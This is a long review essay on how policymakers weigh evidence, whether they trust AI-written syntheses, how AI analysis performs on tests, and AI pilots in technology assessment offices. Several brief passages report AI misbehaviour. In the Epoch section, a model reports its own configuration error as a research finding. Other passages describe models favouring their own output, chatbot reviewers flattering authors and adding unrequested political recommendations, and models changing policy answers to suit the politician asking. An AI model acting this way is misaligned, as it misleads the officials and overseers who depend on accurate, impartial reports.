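The quality of the evidence made little difference to a programme's score. A programme tested in a randomised experiment scored only 2.2 points higher than one tested with a focus group, a difference that could have been chance. A programme tested on a sample of 5,000 scored 3.2 points higher than one tested on a sample of 20. Participants also rated a programme with a large effect as more soundly tested than one with no effect, even when the tests were the same.

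Support also depended on how an effect was described. In the experiment's fictional city, 6% of renters faced eviction, so a cut of 1.5 percentage points was the same as a cut of 25%. Support for a large effect was more than ten points higher when it was described as a percentage change than when it was described in percentage points.

Spohn and colleagues say their results on method agree with earlier work, including a 2025 conjoint study of US state governments by Xu and colleagues. They agree less well with results from Brazil, where mayors paid more for studies with larger samples. The mayors knew only each study's location and sample size, which may be why they noticed sample size. Hjort and colleagues thought even the mayors gave it too little weight.

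The American sample is also unusual. The researchers emailed almost 228,000 people, and 0.7% took part. About 70% of the participants leaned Democratic, and only 2.5%, or roughly 43 people, held elected office. The survey evidence is therefore more about administrators, who would be the readers in an agency writing rules, than about legislators.

Politicians' insensitivity to method may be partly due to ignorance, which training can reduce. Pereira and Zelizer (2026), in *How to Increase Demand for Evidence in Policymaking*, surveyed 3,521 local politicians and concluded that political incentives and limited knowledge of how to judge evidence both held back demand for it. They randomly assigned 150 politicians in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom to a two-hour course on using evidence or an equally long one on citizens' assemblies. The evidence course improved statistical literacy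 and made politicians willing to pay more for evidence, but political incentives still affected how they used it.

Keeble (2026), in *Do Policymakers Distinguish Correlation from Causation?*, is testing whether policymakers find a randomised trial more convincing than a correlation. Up to 250 policymakers read summaries of research on whether text-message reminders get patients out of hospital faster, with some summaries describing a correlation and others a randomised trial. The project runs until March 2027.

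If officials judge a study mainly by its headline number, they are poorly placed to catch errors in an AI-produced analysis. A confident but poorly supported figure would persuade them about as well as a sound one, and better if it were larger. Someone competent therefore has to check the analysis before it reaches them. Spohn and colleagues tested programmes with benefits, not hazards, but if officials judge risks the same way, an analysis that leads with a dramatic worst case will get more attention than a sober one.

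AI could also help supply information that research often omits. Spohn and colleagues used a language model to sort almost 16,000 research documents by what they reported. About 88% described their method, but only about 30% gave costs and fewer than 12% discussed the political context. Much of the missing information can probably be found, and AI could quickly do the tedious work of gathering it for each city or state. An assessment office could safely add costs and existing programmes. Forecasting which politicians would object is riskier, since opponents could easily read the forecast as advice to one side.

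### The Italian experiment on who writes the synthesis

The evidence in these experiments came from human researchers. The most direct test of whether policymakers want evidence from AI comes from Italy, where 813 policymakers chose between evidence syntheses that differed in who or what had produced them. *Policymaker Preferences for Scientific Evidence Synthesis* (Bazzoli, 2025) preregisters the design, and *GenAI* (Burlacu) summarises the results.

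Participants imagined that they had three months to develop a policy proposal on an important issue in their field. They had a fixed budget and could spend part of it on a synthesis of the research. Each then made eight successive choices between two syntheses. The two always differed in how they were produced, and they could also differ in price and delivery time, which the researchers varied at random within realistic limits.

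| Production method | What participants would get | Possible prices | Possible delivery times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | A document by academics or consultants who know the topic | €1,000, €1,500, €2,000, €3,000 or €4,000 | 2 weeks, 1 month or 2 months |
| AI alone | A document that a generative AI model writes automatically | €250, €500, €1,000, €1,500 or €2,000 | 1 day, 1 week or 2 weeks |
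| AI with expert supervision | A document that a generative AI model writes and experts review | €500, €1,000, €1,500, €2,000 or €3,000 | 1 week, 2 weeks or 1 month |

The method depends on the ranges of cost and time overlapping. One participant might choose between an expert synthesis for €1,000 in two weeks and an AI synthesis for €2,000 in the same time, while another might see the expert synthesis cost sixteen times as much and take two months longer. By comparing thousands of such choices, the researchers can work out how much people care whether experts or AI produced the synthesis, and how much extra money or delay they will accept to get the kind they prefer.

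The researchers also randomly assigned each participant to one of two groups. They described the AI to one group as a generic generative model and to the other as "validated", explaining that it had been tested on this task by comparing its output with that of human experts. Both groups read the same description of the expert syntheses.

Participants strongly disliked syntheses by AI alone, even after the researchers accounted for the savings in money and time. They preferred AI with expert review to both other options at the same price and speed. Validation reduced the resistance to AI and increased the preference for the reviewed version. These effects varied with participants' attitudes to AI but not with their gender or institutional role, and the sample included both politicians and administrators.

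People preferred the expert-reviewed AI synthesis at equal cost, and it should usually cost less than one written by experts. Its average price in the experiment was €1,600, compared with €2,300 for experts and €1,050 for AI alone. An office that could deliver on those terms would have a strong offer. The summary does not report effect sizes, so it is unclear how much more people would pay, or how much longer they would wait, for the experts' review.

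The effect of validation is harder to interpret than the preference for review, because participants were told only that somebody had done the tests and did not see the results. In a real parliament, members would want to know who had validated the model, on what subjects and how recently. An assurance from the supplier would persuade fewer of them than one from the parliament's own library. How well AI analysis does in such tests is a separate question, and a model could be labelled validated without deserving it.

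The description of the expert review was similarly vague. It left out the experts' names, how long they spent on the document, and whether they checked it against the sources. The option therefore falls slightly short of AI-assisted analysis, because nobody signs the result. A signature would probably have made the option more attractive, but describing the review as hurried might have made it less attractive.

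Both the sample and the researchers' own interests are reasons for caution. The researchers had hoped for 1,000 to 1,300 respondents from a list of 13,000 contacts. If they invited everyone on the list, about 6% took part, and people interested in research were probably overrepresented. The institute is also developing its own AI evidence tool for policymakers, described in FBK-IRVAPP's *PolicyAId*, and a finding that policymakers like validated AI backed by experts suits that project. Registering the design in advance limits how far this interest could have affected the analysis, but not how far it could have affected the wording of the options.

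The syntheses were also about whether policies work, and there are usually studies of that to summarise. Much of a risk analysis for a new technology is judgement about things that have not happened yet, and participants might have resisted AI even more in that case.

### Briefing notes by an early model

Safaei and Longo's *The End of the Policy Analyst?* reports an older experiment that used actual briefing notes instead of descriptions of them. Software wrote some notes, people wrote others, and people edited a third set that software had drafted. Two panels of retired senior public servants marked the notes as if they were senior officials such as deputy ministers. The researchers told only one panel that software had written some of the notes.

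The panels did not find the software's own notes useful, but their comments suggested that such notes could supplement the work of human analysts. The software appears to have been GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT. It could write fluent paragraphs but had little ability to stay on a subject or reason about it, so we can't infer from its failure what a current model would produce.

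The design is worth repeating with current models. When only one panel knows about the software, researchers can separate readers' opinions of the text from their opinions of its origin. The Italian experiment measured only opinions of origin, because participants saw descriptions of the syntheses but did not read them. The same official could well reject AI analysis when choosing from a list of options but rate it highly after reading it.

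### How far AI advice moves people

Preferring a source is also different from giving weight to its advice. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) measured that weight with 377 Americans. ("DGP" stands for data-generating process, which here means how the AI arrived at its answers.) Participants estimated from photographs of faces the probability that each person was over 21. An "AI Assistant" then told them that the person was more likely over 21, or more likely under, and they could revise their estimate. They earned more for accurate estimates.

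On average, people moved about seven percentage points towards the AI's answer. They moved most when it contradicted a view they held strongly, and hardly at all when it agreed with one. The pattern was the same whether or not the researchers told participants how accurate the AI was and how it had learned the task.

This is nearly the reverse of the Danish result, where councillors did worst with evidence that contradicted their views, probably because nobody has a political stake in a stranger's age. If so, the experiment shows that people will let an AI correct them on a factual question when they have an incentive to be right. An assessment contains many questions of this kind, such as how many people a chemical has reached, alongside questions that divide parties.

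Most officials will consult more than one source. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) studied how people combine advice using a "City Manager Game", in which 69 people made forecasts about municipal tasks, received advice, and then made a final forecast. The advice was labelled as coming from an organisation's AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. When participants had advice from both AI systems, they used both but kept about a third of the total weight on their own first forecast. When getting the personal assistant's advice took an extra step, some people didn't try to get it, and others tried but failed.

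Liu and Sinchaisri also worked out what an adviser should do if the reader might consult an AI. Suppose an office believes the right number is 10 and knows that popular chatbots give 14. A reader who averages the two will end up at 12. To get her to 10, the office would have to tell her 6. But if she never asks the chatbot, she will believe 6, which is further from 10 than 12 is. The office cannot fix this by choosing a better number, because it does not know whether she will ask the chatbot. The expected error is greatest when some readers consult the chatbot and others don't.

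In the game, participants who received advice shifted in this way made smaller errors on average than those who received unadjusted advice, though errors remained. A public office that did the same would lose its reputation the first time a journalist compared its figure with its working papers. It can instead discuss the chatbots' usual answer openly and explain why its own answer differs. That would be a new task for assessment offices, and it seems a sensible one now that any member's staff can ask a chatbot for a second opinion in seconds.

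### When AI text is the default

The Italian policymakers knew how each synthesis had been produced and chose between them. In 2026, people often don't know how the analysis they read was produced and have no other version to choose. A colleague's memo may be partly written by AI, and a legislator may get an AI summary of an expert report because her assistant didn't have time to read the full text. Even the cheapest and fastest option in the experiment cost €250 and took a day, while a chatbot answers at once for almost nothing. Without the chatbot, people would often have no analysis at all, and the experiment did not offer that option.

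People who already use AI for policy work seem to choose tools by how much they will have to defend the result. In *Learning from AVA* (2026), participants used general chatbots for ideas, outlines and polishing, and used AVA, an AI tool built on the World Bank's publications, for specific facts that needed a citation and a page number. One participant praised AVA for drawing out policy recommendations that some other AI tools did not give. But OTA avoided recommendations for most of its existence to keep the trust of both parties, so users' approval of a tool is not a good guide to whether it would suit a parliament.

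These are users' accounts of their own habits, which can be unreliable, particularly about influence. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), climate scientists wrote an assessment starting from an AI system's draft, then answered a survey. None fully trusted the AI, and 31% did not trust it at all, but all said it had at least doubled their speed. Asked whether the draft had anchored their thinking, 31% agreed, 23% disagreed and the rest were neutral. The percentages are consistent with a group of only 13 people, and the scientists did add most of the final report's content. But if experts who distrust a draft can't say whether it influenced them, a busy legislative assistant is unlikely to know either.

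The Italian result probably predicts what officials will accept in public better than what they will use in private. A politician asked in a debate where a figure came from will want to name an expert, but she may have formed her view of the problem weeks earlier from an AI summary that nobody checked. That would be conceptual use, but without a published report to trace it to.

Watching officials over time would test this better than asking them to choose, and a trial in Sri Lanka is due to do that. De Silva (2026), in *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use*, registered in June, plans to randomly assign about 60 mid-level and senior officials who draft or review policy documents, half to an AI service and half to a comparison group. The service searches a library of Sri Lankan government documents and evaluations by development agencies, summarises them in a chat,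 and links its findings to the sources. Access was to run from September 2026 to the end of September 2027. The researchers will survey the officials about their attitudes and practice, and examine how far the officials' policy documents use evidence.

The trial has no results yet. With 30 people in each group, it can reliably detect only a large effect, of about 0.7 standard deviations, so it could easily miss a modest benefit. The comparison group can presumably also use ordinary chatbots, so the trial may measure what a curated library adds to AI that officials already have. For an assessment office deciding whether to build its own tool, that is more useful than a comparison with officials who have no AI.

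## How good AI-produced analysis is when tested

The Italian policymakers resisted AI syntheses less when the researchers described the model as validated. No single test could validate a model for risk analysis, because the work has several parts and only some have answers that can be looked up. The polygraph dispute of the 1980s involved both kinds of part.

| Part of the analysis | Example from the polygraph dispute | How to mark it | When the answer is known |
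|---|---|---|---|
| Finding studies | Locating the 24 acceptable studies | Compare with an expert's list | At once |
| Summarising them | Reporting how many innocent people failed the test | Compare with the studies | At once |
| Short-range forecasts | Whether the Defense Department would expand testing within a year | Wait | Within a year |
| Long-range harms | How many honest employees would lose their jobs | Wait, if anyone keeps records | After decades, or never |
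| Effects of options | Whether a ban on screening would lead to more theft | Observe only the option that Congress chose | Partly, years later |
| Framing and values | Whether to ask if the test was valid or if it was useful | No agreed way | Never |

The best AI systems are now very good at the third row. The evidence on the first two rows is older and more mixed. Legislators want assessments mainly for the last three rows, but the available tests for those only measure something related.

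### Finding studies and judging their strength

A service that writes rapid evidence reviews for Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office ran the trial closest to an assessment office's work. *Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools* (Avis, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes how ten researchers used AI on 19 reports between October 2024 and April 2025, most of them reviews that normally take six days. They had a chat tool running on models such as GPT-4, a research assistant that searches academic papers, and software for systematic reviews.

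They then placed each report on a grid by how easy the tool was to use and how much it helped answer the question. They rated the tools "ideal" for four reports, "tolerable" for one, "superficial" for eleven and "no use" for three. The tools helped most at the start, when a researcher was getting to know a subject or narrowing the question, and less with judging sources or writing. Comments on speed were 44% positive and 6% negative, while comments on quality were 22% positive and 28% negative.

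These are researchers' opinions, since nobody compared the accuracy of reviews written with and without AI. The project also banned uploading documents, for legal reasons, and told the researchers not to use AI to write the text, so the trial is little evidence of how good AI-produced analysis is. The tools are also out of date. Avis and colleagues mention Haman and Školník, who found in 2023 that two-thirds of the papers ChatGPT offered them did not exist and advised against using it. Two years later they tested ChatGPT with its Deep Research feature and strongly recommended it.

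Some of the problems came more from the tools' sources than from the quality of the model. The research assistant favoured heavily cited papers, typically by academics in the Global North, and the chat tool had access only to public information. A better model limited to the same sources would miss the same things. With a new technology, the first warning could easily be in a little-cited paper or a company's unpublished data.

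Analysts must decide how much to trust each study they find. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, automated this step in Policy Atlas, its AI tool for gathering evidence on which policies work. According to Nesta's *Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool*, a language model first gave each document up to five stars, but the ratings were inconsistent and users could not tell where they came from. In the new version, the model only classifies each document by type, and fixed rules assign the stars, from one for expert opinion to five for a systematic review, with a penalty for causal studies with small samples.

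GPT-5.2, the best of the three models Nesta tried, chose the right category for 76.7% of 90 documents that people had already labelled. The star ratings are also based on the type of study, as judged from its title and abstract, so a careless trial gets the same rating as a careful one of the same size.

Showing the category is still a good idea, because officials in the conjoint experiment gave little weight to a study's method. But the scale suits questions about what works, which people have often studied. Evidence about a new technology's dangers is mostly expert opinion, early laboratory results and comparisons with older technologies, so an assessment might show only one-star sources whether or not the danger was real. Nesta accepts that no single hierarchy suits every policy area and keeps low-ranked evidence visible.

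### Summaries that change the meaning

Neither test checked whether a summary keeps the meaning of its source. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) and the company Imbue, in a study of consultation responses, found that models overgeneralise or change the meaning of what they summarise.

The polygraph review shows why this matters. A summary that said "polygraphs catch 86% of liars" would quote OTA's figure correctly but apply it too broadly, because the figure came only from investigations of specific incidents. People make this kind of mistake too, as Alan Wheat almost did on the House floor, but a model could make it in hundreds of summaries before anyone noticed.

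Readers can catch a made-up reference fairly easily by searching for the paper, but to notice that a summary has left out a qualification, they have to read the paper. A good test of summaries would therefore check whether each one kept the study's population, setting and range of results, as well as whether its numbers were right.

### Forecasts against the best humans

Forecasting has the best tests because predictions can eventually be checked against what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems' predictions of future events with those of superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. Some questions come from data series, such as share prices, and others from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

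The Brier score is a common measure of forecasting accuracy. It is the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Someone who gives a 70% chance to an event that happens scores 0.09. In an earlier round, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 and the superforecasters scored 0.081. The institute projected that models would catch up with superforecasters in late 2026.

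The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's system, the best of these, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It also ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, which often need judgement about one-off events.

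Good Judgment, the superforecasters' own company, disputes this. Its *Not So Fast* argues that the models are being compared with human forecasts from a single round in 2024, and the institute agrees that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's earlier *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) objected that claims of parity relied on the data-series questions, where AI has the biggest advantage. In April the superforecasters still led on market questions, by 80.3 to 75.8, but by July Cassi had overtaken them.

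*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) raises a more serious objection for risk analysis. ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price along with each market question. By August, it had tested 527 forecasters, and 442 of those with enough results had done worse than the price. None, including Cassi and the superforecasters, had clearly beaten it. An entrant can therefore do well by staying close to the price, but the dangers of a new technology rarely have one.

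A second competition, run by the forecasting site Metaculus, avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having a team of ten professionals answer the same questions as the bots in the same season. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December, that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap well within what chance could produce. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In summer 2026, four of the professionals still beat every individual bot.

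Both competitions suggest that the best systems now forecast about as well as the best humans on questions like these. Not every system is that good, since a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by about 12 points. An office would have to choose its forecasting system carefully, and could not assume that the chatbot its researchers already use would be as good.

### Judging new technologies

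Most of those questions were about politics, economics and the news, but two tests are closer to technology. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked 19 models and two groups of people to rank 30 technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The models and people all used the same anonymous 500-word summaries. They made their predictions between 31 October and 2 November 2025, while the projects were still open, so no model could have had access to the results.

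The researchers measured how closely each ranking matched the sums raised, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.74, and several other models scored more than 0.6. The best of three investors with business-school training scored 0.45, the worst scored 0.04, and the combined ranking of 346 managers scored 0.19. The gap between Gemini and the best investor just missed statistical significance (p = 0.063). Luck is also more likely to have raised the top score among 19 models than among three investors, although it would not explain so many high scores.

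Claude models came near the bottom of the AI rankings despite being among the strongest on most common benchmarks, so an assessment office could not have picked the right model from its general reputation. Combining human judgements with the models' also did not beat the best model alone. If that is typical, expert review may add little to the accuracy of a forecast, and the case for it would have to rest on the other parts of the analysis. The evidence is mixed, though, as *From Prediction to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) cites work in which help from language models made human forecasters 23% more accurate.

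The second test covers a period closer to that of a technology assessment. In *Can Large Language Models Estimate the Likely Technological Impact of Scientific Research?*, Tao, Thelwall and colleagues (2026) had three models score 107,615 biotechnology papers from 1980 to 2015 on how much they would influence later inventions. The models received each paper's title and abstract, and details such as its authors and funding. The researchers compared the scores with the number of patents that cited each paper.

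GPT-5-mini did best overall. Papers it rated highly for impact after ten years were 10.6 times as likely as randomly selected papers to be among the most cited, but they included only 56% of the most cited papers. High ratings on a second score, based on features such as whether the paper described a usable method, covered 89% of the most cited papers but went to many more papers overall. The models were much worse at judging single papers. The correlation between score and citations was only 0.49 in pharmacology, one of the best fields, and 0.11 in the social sciences.

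But the models were judging past research, and a model that scores an early paper on CRISPR gene editing was also trained on thousands of later articles about CRISPR. Tao and colleagues say their comparison does not show that the models can forecast in real time. Patents also measure influence, not harm. A model that can pick out the important papers could still help an office with horizon scanning by reducing thousands of papers to a list short enough for an expert to read. The expert would then have to work out what could go wrong.

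### Simulating policies

An assessment also has to compare options, and AI can produce such comparisons in huge numbers. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) simulated measures that members of the public had suggested against three harms from generative AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. For each set of measures tested, a language model rewrote short stories about the harm as if the measures were in force. Then o3-mini, an OpenAI model, rated how severe the harm seemed in the rewritten stories and how many people it affected. The 31 measures against political manipulation alone can be combined in more than two billion ways, so an algorithm searched for good combinations by repeatedly mixing and altering the best so far.

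Barnett and colleagues compared o3-mini's ratings with those of 109 Americans on 18 of the stories. The correlations were 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for the number affected and 0.62 for plausibility. The model is therefore a reasonable substitute for the average person's reaction to a story, but its ratings don't show whether a measure works. If a model rewrites the story on the assumption that labelling AI content reduces manipulation, then manipulation will fall in the story. The researchers state that they measure perceived harm, and they offer the method as a way to choose options for proper study.

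The researchers' most useful result is that the algorithm's recommendation depended heavily on the weights given to harm, cost and public support. When only harm counted, it chose an average of eleven measures, some of which the researchers had already judged unworkable, such as making it illegal to use AI to misrepresent facts. When all three counted equally, it chose one or two. The choice of weights is a question of values, and no test can show which are right. A committee could use such a tool to see what its own priorities imply, but an office that set the weights itself and published only the winning combination would be making the committee's decision for it.

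### Open-ended research

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives models tasks from its own work to test whether they can choose what to examine, notice when something has gone wrong and decide which findings matter, as researchers must. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round in which six models attempted eleven tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff judged the output by the standard they apply to colleagues' work.

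In that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) still calls this a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of its runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

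The next Claude model did better, and the next GPT model scored the same as before. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 17 November 2026) found that none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

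This last habit weakens the case for using AI to review drafts for slant, one of the tasks proposed for it in assessment offices. A model's review of its own draft might be worth very little. The mistake in the experiment with the answer limit is also a warning about AI-produced analysis, because it would look like any other result in a finished report. Someone would have to check the raw output to find it, as a good peer reviewer might.

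Epoch set the standard itself, and some of it is house style, such as how much information belongs in a chart. An assessment office would have different requirements, some of them harder to meet, such as being fair to people who disagree. But the same pattern appeared in the British trial, where much older tools did better on narrow tasks than on complex questions.

### What a forecasting score leaves out

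Much of the skill in a technology assessment is in choosing the questions, which forecasting competitions don't test because they give entrants the questions. For example, even a perfect forecaster would not have helped the House committee with polygraphs unless someone had thought to ask about confessions.

Miles, Wakimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases*, similarly think AI can do least at the first stage of horizon scanning, when an organisation decides what to look for, because that depends on its goals and values. In 2024 they asked the chatbot Copilot for early signs of disease outbreaks, then for signs that an outbreak would spread, and got practically identical answers. A current model would probably do better, but someone would still have to decide whether, say, a threat to farmers mattered as much as a threat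 to hospitals.

Forecasting scores are also very insensitive to errors about rare disasters. If an event has a true probability p and a forecaster says q, her expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², and she controls only the second term. Suppose a new industrial process has a 1% chance each year of an accident that kills 10,000 people. One forecaster says 1% and another says 0.1%. The second expects 10 deaths a year instead of 100, but her expected score is worse by only 0.000081, about 1/250 of the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters. A competition would need an enormous number of such questions to tell the two forecasters apart, and a legislator deciding whether to license the process needs to know which of them is right.

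Choosing between options involves predicting what would happen under each, but we observe only the outcome of the option chosen. The forecast can also change the outcome. Pérez-Ortiz warns that a prediction can come true because decision makers act on it. Risk analysis more often has the opposite problem, since a good warning leads to precautions that prevent the harm, and forecasting scores then count the warning as a mistake.

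### Rerunning old assessments

A fairer test would have an AI system redo old assessments using only what people knew at the time, and then compare both versions with what happened. It might work like this:

1. Choose perhaps twenty assessments, including poor and forgotten ones as well as the famous successes.
2. Give the system the committee's original question and only documents from before the original report.
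3. Ask for a fixed number of harms, with a probability and a date for each, along with the options.
4. Have experts extract the same information from the original report.
5. Have other experts, from different political camps and unaware of which version is which, mark both against the record.

Fixing the number of harms matters because a system that lists a hundred will include most of the real ones. Similarly, the broader of Tao and colleagues' two scores identified more of the important papers because it rated more papers highly. The test also has to mark the human reports, to show whether a score of 60% is good. Using markers from different sides of the debate would show how much the score depended on politics. Ashton Carter's 1984 paper on missile defence would be a good case, because experts disagreed strongly about it at the time.

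The main difficulty is finding a model trained only on text from before the assessment. Any current model's training data covers the 1988 polygraph law, and nobody can check whether a model told to ignore that information has done so. Developers could train a model only on text from before 1983, but there is much less digital text from that period, so a poor result might reflect the shortage of training data more than the method. More recent assessments would suit the test better because more text is available. For TAB's 2011 study of a long power cut, for example, a developer could train a model on a large part of the web.

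Search tools can also let in later information. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of claims that AI has matched superforecasters, discusses a system that scored 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111 on questions whose answers were already known. Its developers estimated that leaks affected 1.65% of its search results. At that rate, a system that read 60 results for each question would see about one leaked page per question.

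Even a clean test could not score every claim in an analysis. TAB's power-cut study described what would happen if the electricity failed for a long time, and it would not be wrong if that never happened. Markers could check some parts, such as how long emergency generators last, but they would have to leave the central warning unscored or judge it by its reasoning.

An office could also test AI on an assessment that has not been written yet. TAB, whose parent institute in Karlsruhe has been trying out AI tools, is about to study the risks of AI agents. On the day the project begins, it could give an AI system the same brief and deposit the result in a public archive, as Csaszar and colleagues did with their predictions before the Kickstarter projects closed. Experts could compare the two reports when TAB's comes out, and compare both with events five years later. The test would cost very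 little, and the AI system could not have seen the answers in advance. But nobody would still be using that model by the time the results arrived, so the office would have to repeat the test with each new model and rely on tests against old assessments for quick results.

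## AI at work in assessment offices, parliaments and regulators

TAB has tried out AI in its own work since spring 2024, when some of its staff formed a working group called TAKI. They already knew the subject, because the Bundestag had asked TAB in early 2023 to study language models. The group held workshops to choose tasks, asked assessment offices elsewhere in Europe and in the United States about their plans, and gained a data scientist in February 2025 (Riousset, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025, *Generative AI and parliamentary TA*). Research evaluation specialists from TAB's parent institute in Karlsruhe help to assess the experiments.

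### Finding trends in 1.2 million posts

In one pilot, TAB looked for trends in infrastructure systems as part of its foresight work. Its researchers read selected documents for this, and they added a computer analysis of more than 1.2 million social media posts and newspaper articles. Mehler, Albrecht and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and parliamentary TA*, a later article in the same series, describe roughly these steps:

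1. Researchers chose terms that describe an infrastructure system and turned them into search queries.
2. Software retrieved the matching posts and articles.
3. A program cleaned the texts and sorted them by topic.
4. Generative AI summarised the topics.
5. Researchers displayed and interpreted the results.

The third step, topic modelling, doesn't require a list of topics beforehand. TAB's version uses BERT, an early language model that converts each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The program then groups texts with similar numbers and treats each group as a topic.

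The results helped the researchers confirm what they had found by reading, notice gaps and see how developments were connected. But an unbalanced collection of texts distorted some results and others were false, so checking took a long time.

A researcher can check how often the program puts a post under the wrong topic by reading a random sample. About 400 posts are enough to estimate the error rate to within five percentage points, whether the collection contains 10,000 posts or 1.2 million. But a sample cannot show what the collection lacks. If the engineers who maintain a system rarely post about it, their worries will be missing from the sample too, and only someone who talks to them or reads their trade journals will notice. TAB therefore still needs the manual search, which takes additional time.

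Grouping similar texts also favours subjects that many people already discuss. The earliest sign of a problem could well be a handful of posts, too few for the program to group, so the method seems better suited to checking an existing list of trends than to creating one.

### Chatbots as reviewers

The other pilot was meant to give authors quick feedback on their drafts. TAB set up three chatbots to review texts against quality criteria for policy advice. One played the part of a scientific advisory board and another that of a policy adviser. The third played a "societal sounding board", a panel of people from across society, and commented on whether a text was inclusive, accessible and likely to resonate with the public. In October 2025 the group took the chatbots to a meeting in Bern, where EPTA practitioners tried them on an EPTA report.

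The chatbots were good at finding redundant passages and claims based more on hype than on events. The practitioners also found their suggestions on wording, readability and possible bias helpful. But the feedback was incomplete, too generous about the good parts of the report, and sometimes went beyond the request, for example by including political recommendations. Some practitioners thought the chatbots took more time than they saved, while others liked having the extra information.

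For a parliamentary office, the unrequested recommendations are the most serious of these faults, because TAB's reports offer options that the rapporteurs of every parliamentary group have to accept. In this pilot the chatbots only commented on a text, so its author could ignore the recommendations. The risk would be greater if a model drafted the options.

Flattery makes a reviewer less useful, since authors need objections more than praise, and a model may flatter more when told who the reader is. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* describes small tests in which researchers asked models which policy the evidence most strongly supported, and changed only the politician the answer was for. In one case, replacing a prominent Social Democrat with a prominent Christian Democrat reversed the answer, even though the prompt repeatedly asked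 for an evidence-based one. Other prompts did not have this effect, so it is unclear how common it is. TAB could routinely check for it by asking the same question on behalf of each parliamentary group and looking for answers that change.

Mehler and colleagues do not report comparing the chatbots' comments with those of human reviewers. An office that has kept outside experts' comments on its old drafts could make this comparison with little work, by counting how many of the experts' objections the chatbots also raised and how many of the chatbots' additional objections were worth acting on. Mehler and colleagues suggest replacing the single chatbot with a panel of chatbots. If all the chatbots on the panel run on one model, though, they will probably miss many of the same problems.

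### Time saved in assessment offices

According to Mehler and colleagues, AI has not yet saved TAB significant time overall on its more complex uses, because overseeing the output takes technical expertise and a lot of time. It has saved time on small, repetitive tasks such as translations and image descriptions, and on intermediate steps in larger studies. This is probably because the output of those tasks is easier to check. A bilingual reader can compare a translation with the original, but an expert checking a summary of a research field needs to know what the summary left out.

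The Karlsruhe researchers have also interviewed four TAB employees. The interviews suggest that work has become somewhat faster, although staff are still testing many of the tools, and that people produce more text with AI, which others need AI to get through. If so, some of the time saved in writing is lost to reading, which would be bad for overloaded parliamentary staff. The interviewers also think the work may be shifting from writing towards selecting data and controlling quality.

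The Norwegian Board of Technology tested AI more systematically. Its *Artificial intelligence in technology assessment* explains how staff listed typical tasks in three phases (trend analysis and project design, the study itself, and communication), tried assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on them, and logged the results. The final report, *Artificial intelligence in knowledge work* (2026), covers 35 tasks, including mapping experts and stakeholders, horizon scanning, writing scenarios and running virtual expert groups. Project managers judged reliability, relevance and legitimacy, as well as the time each task took. The first three criteria are close to the three conditions of credibility, salience and legitimacy.

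The Norwegian Board of Technology found the AI tools it tested useful for discussing and challenging ideas early in a project, and for well-defined tasks such as summaries, translations and meeting notes. Their effect on productivity, relevance and overall quality was smaller than the staff had expected. The Board calls these findings preliminary, and they are weak evidence about the models available now because the tests ended in autumn 2025.

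The agreement between the German and Norwegian offices is weaker evidence than it looks. EPTA has held workshops on the subject since May 2024, so the two offices probably started with similar ideas about what to try. "Less than expected" also depends on how much the staff expected. By contrast, the climate scientists who wrote an assessment from an AI system's draft all said it had at least doubled their speed. They began with a draft of the whole document, whereas the two offices mostly used AI for separate tasks, which might explain the difference.

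Other offices are also working out how to use AI tools. *Addressing Generative AI in Technology Assessment and Scientific Policy Advice* (2025), a poster by researchers at TAB and in Karlsruhe, presents the views of the Norwegian Board, GAO, Britain's POST, Finland's Committee for the Future and the Autonomy Institute, a British think tank. POST and the Finnish committee, like TAB, use digital methods to search large amounts of text for their foresight work. Jahnel and colleagues credit GAO with the idea of having AI follow committee calendars. This seems one of the better uses for an assessment office, partly because anyone can catch a mistake by looking up the date of a hearing.

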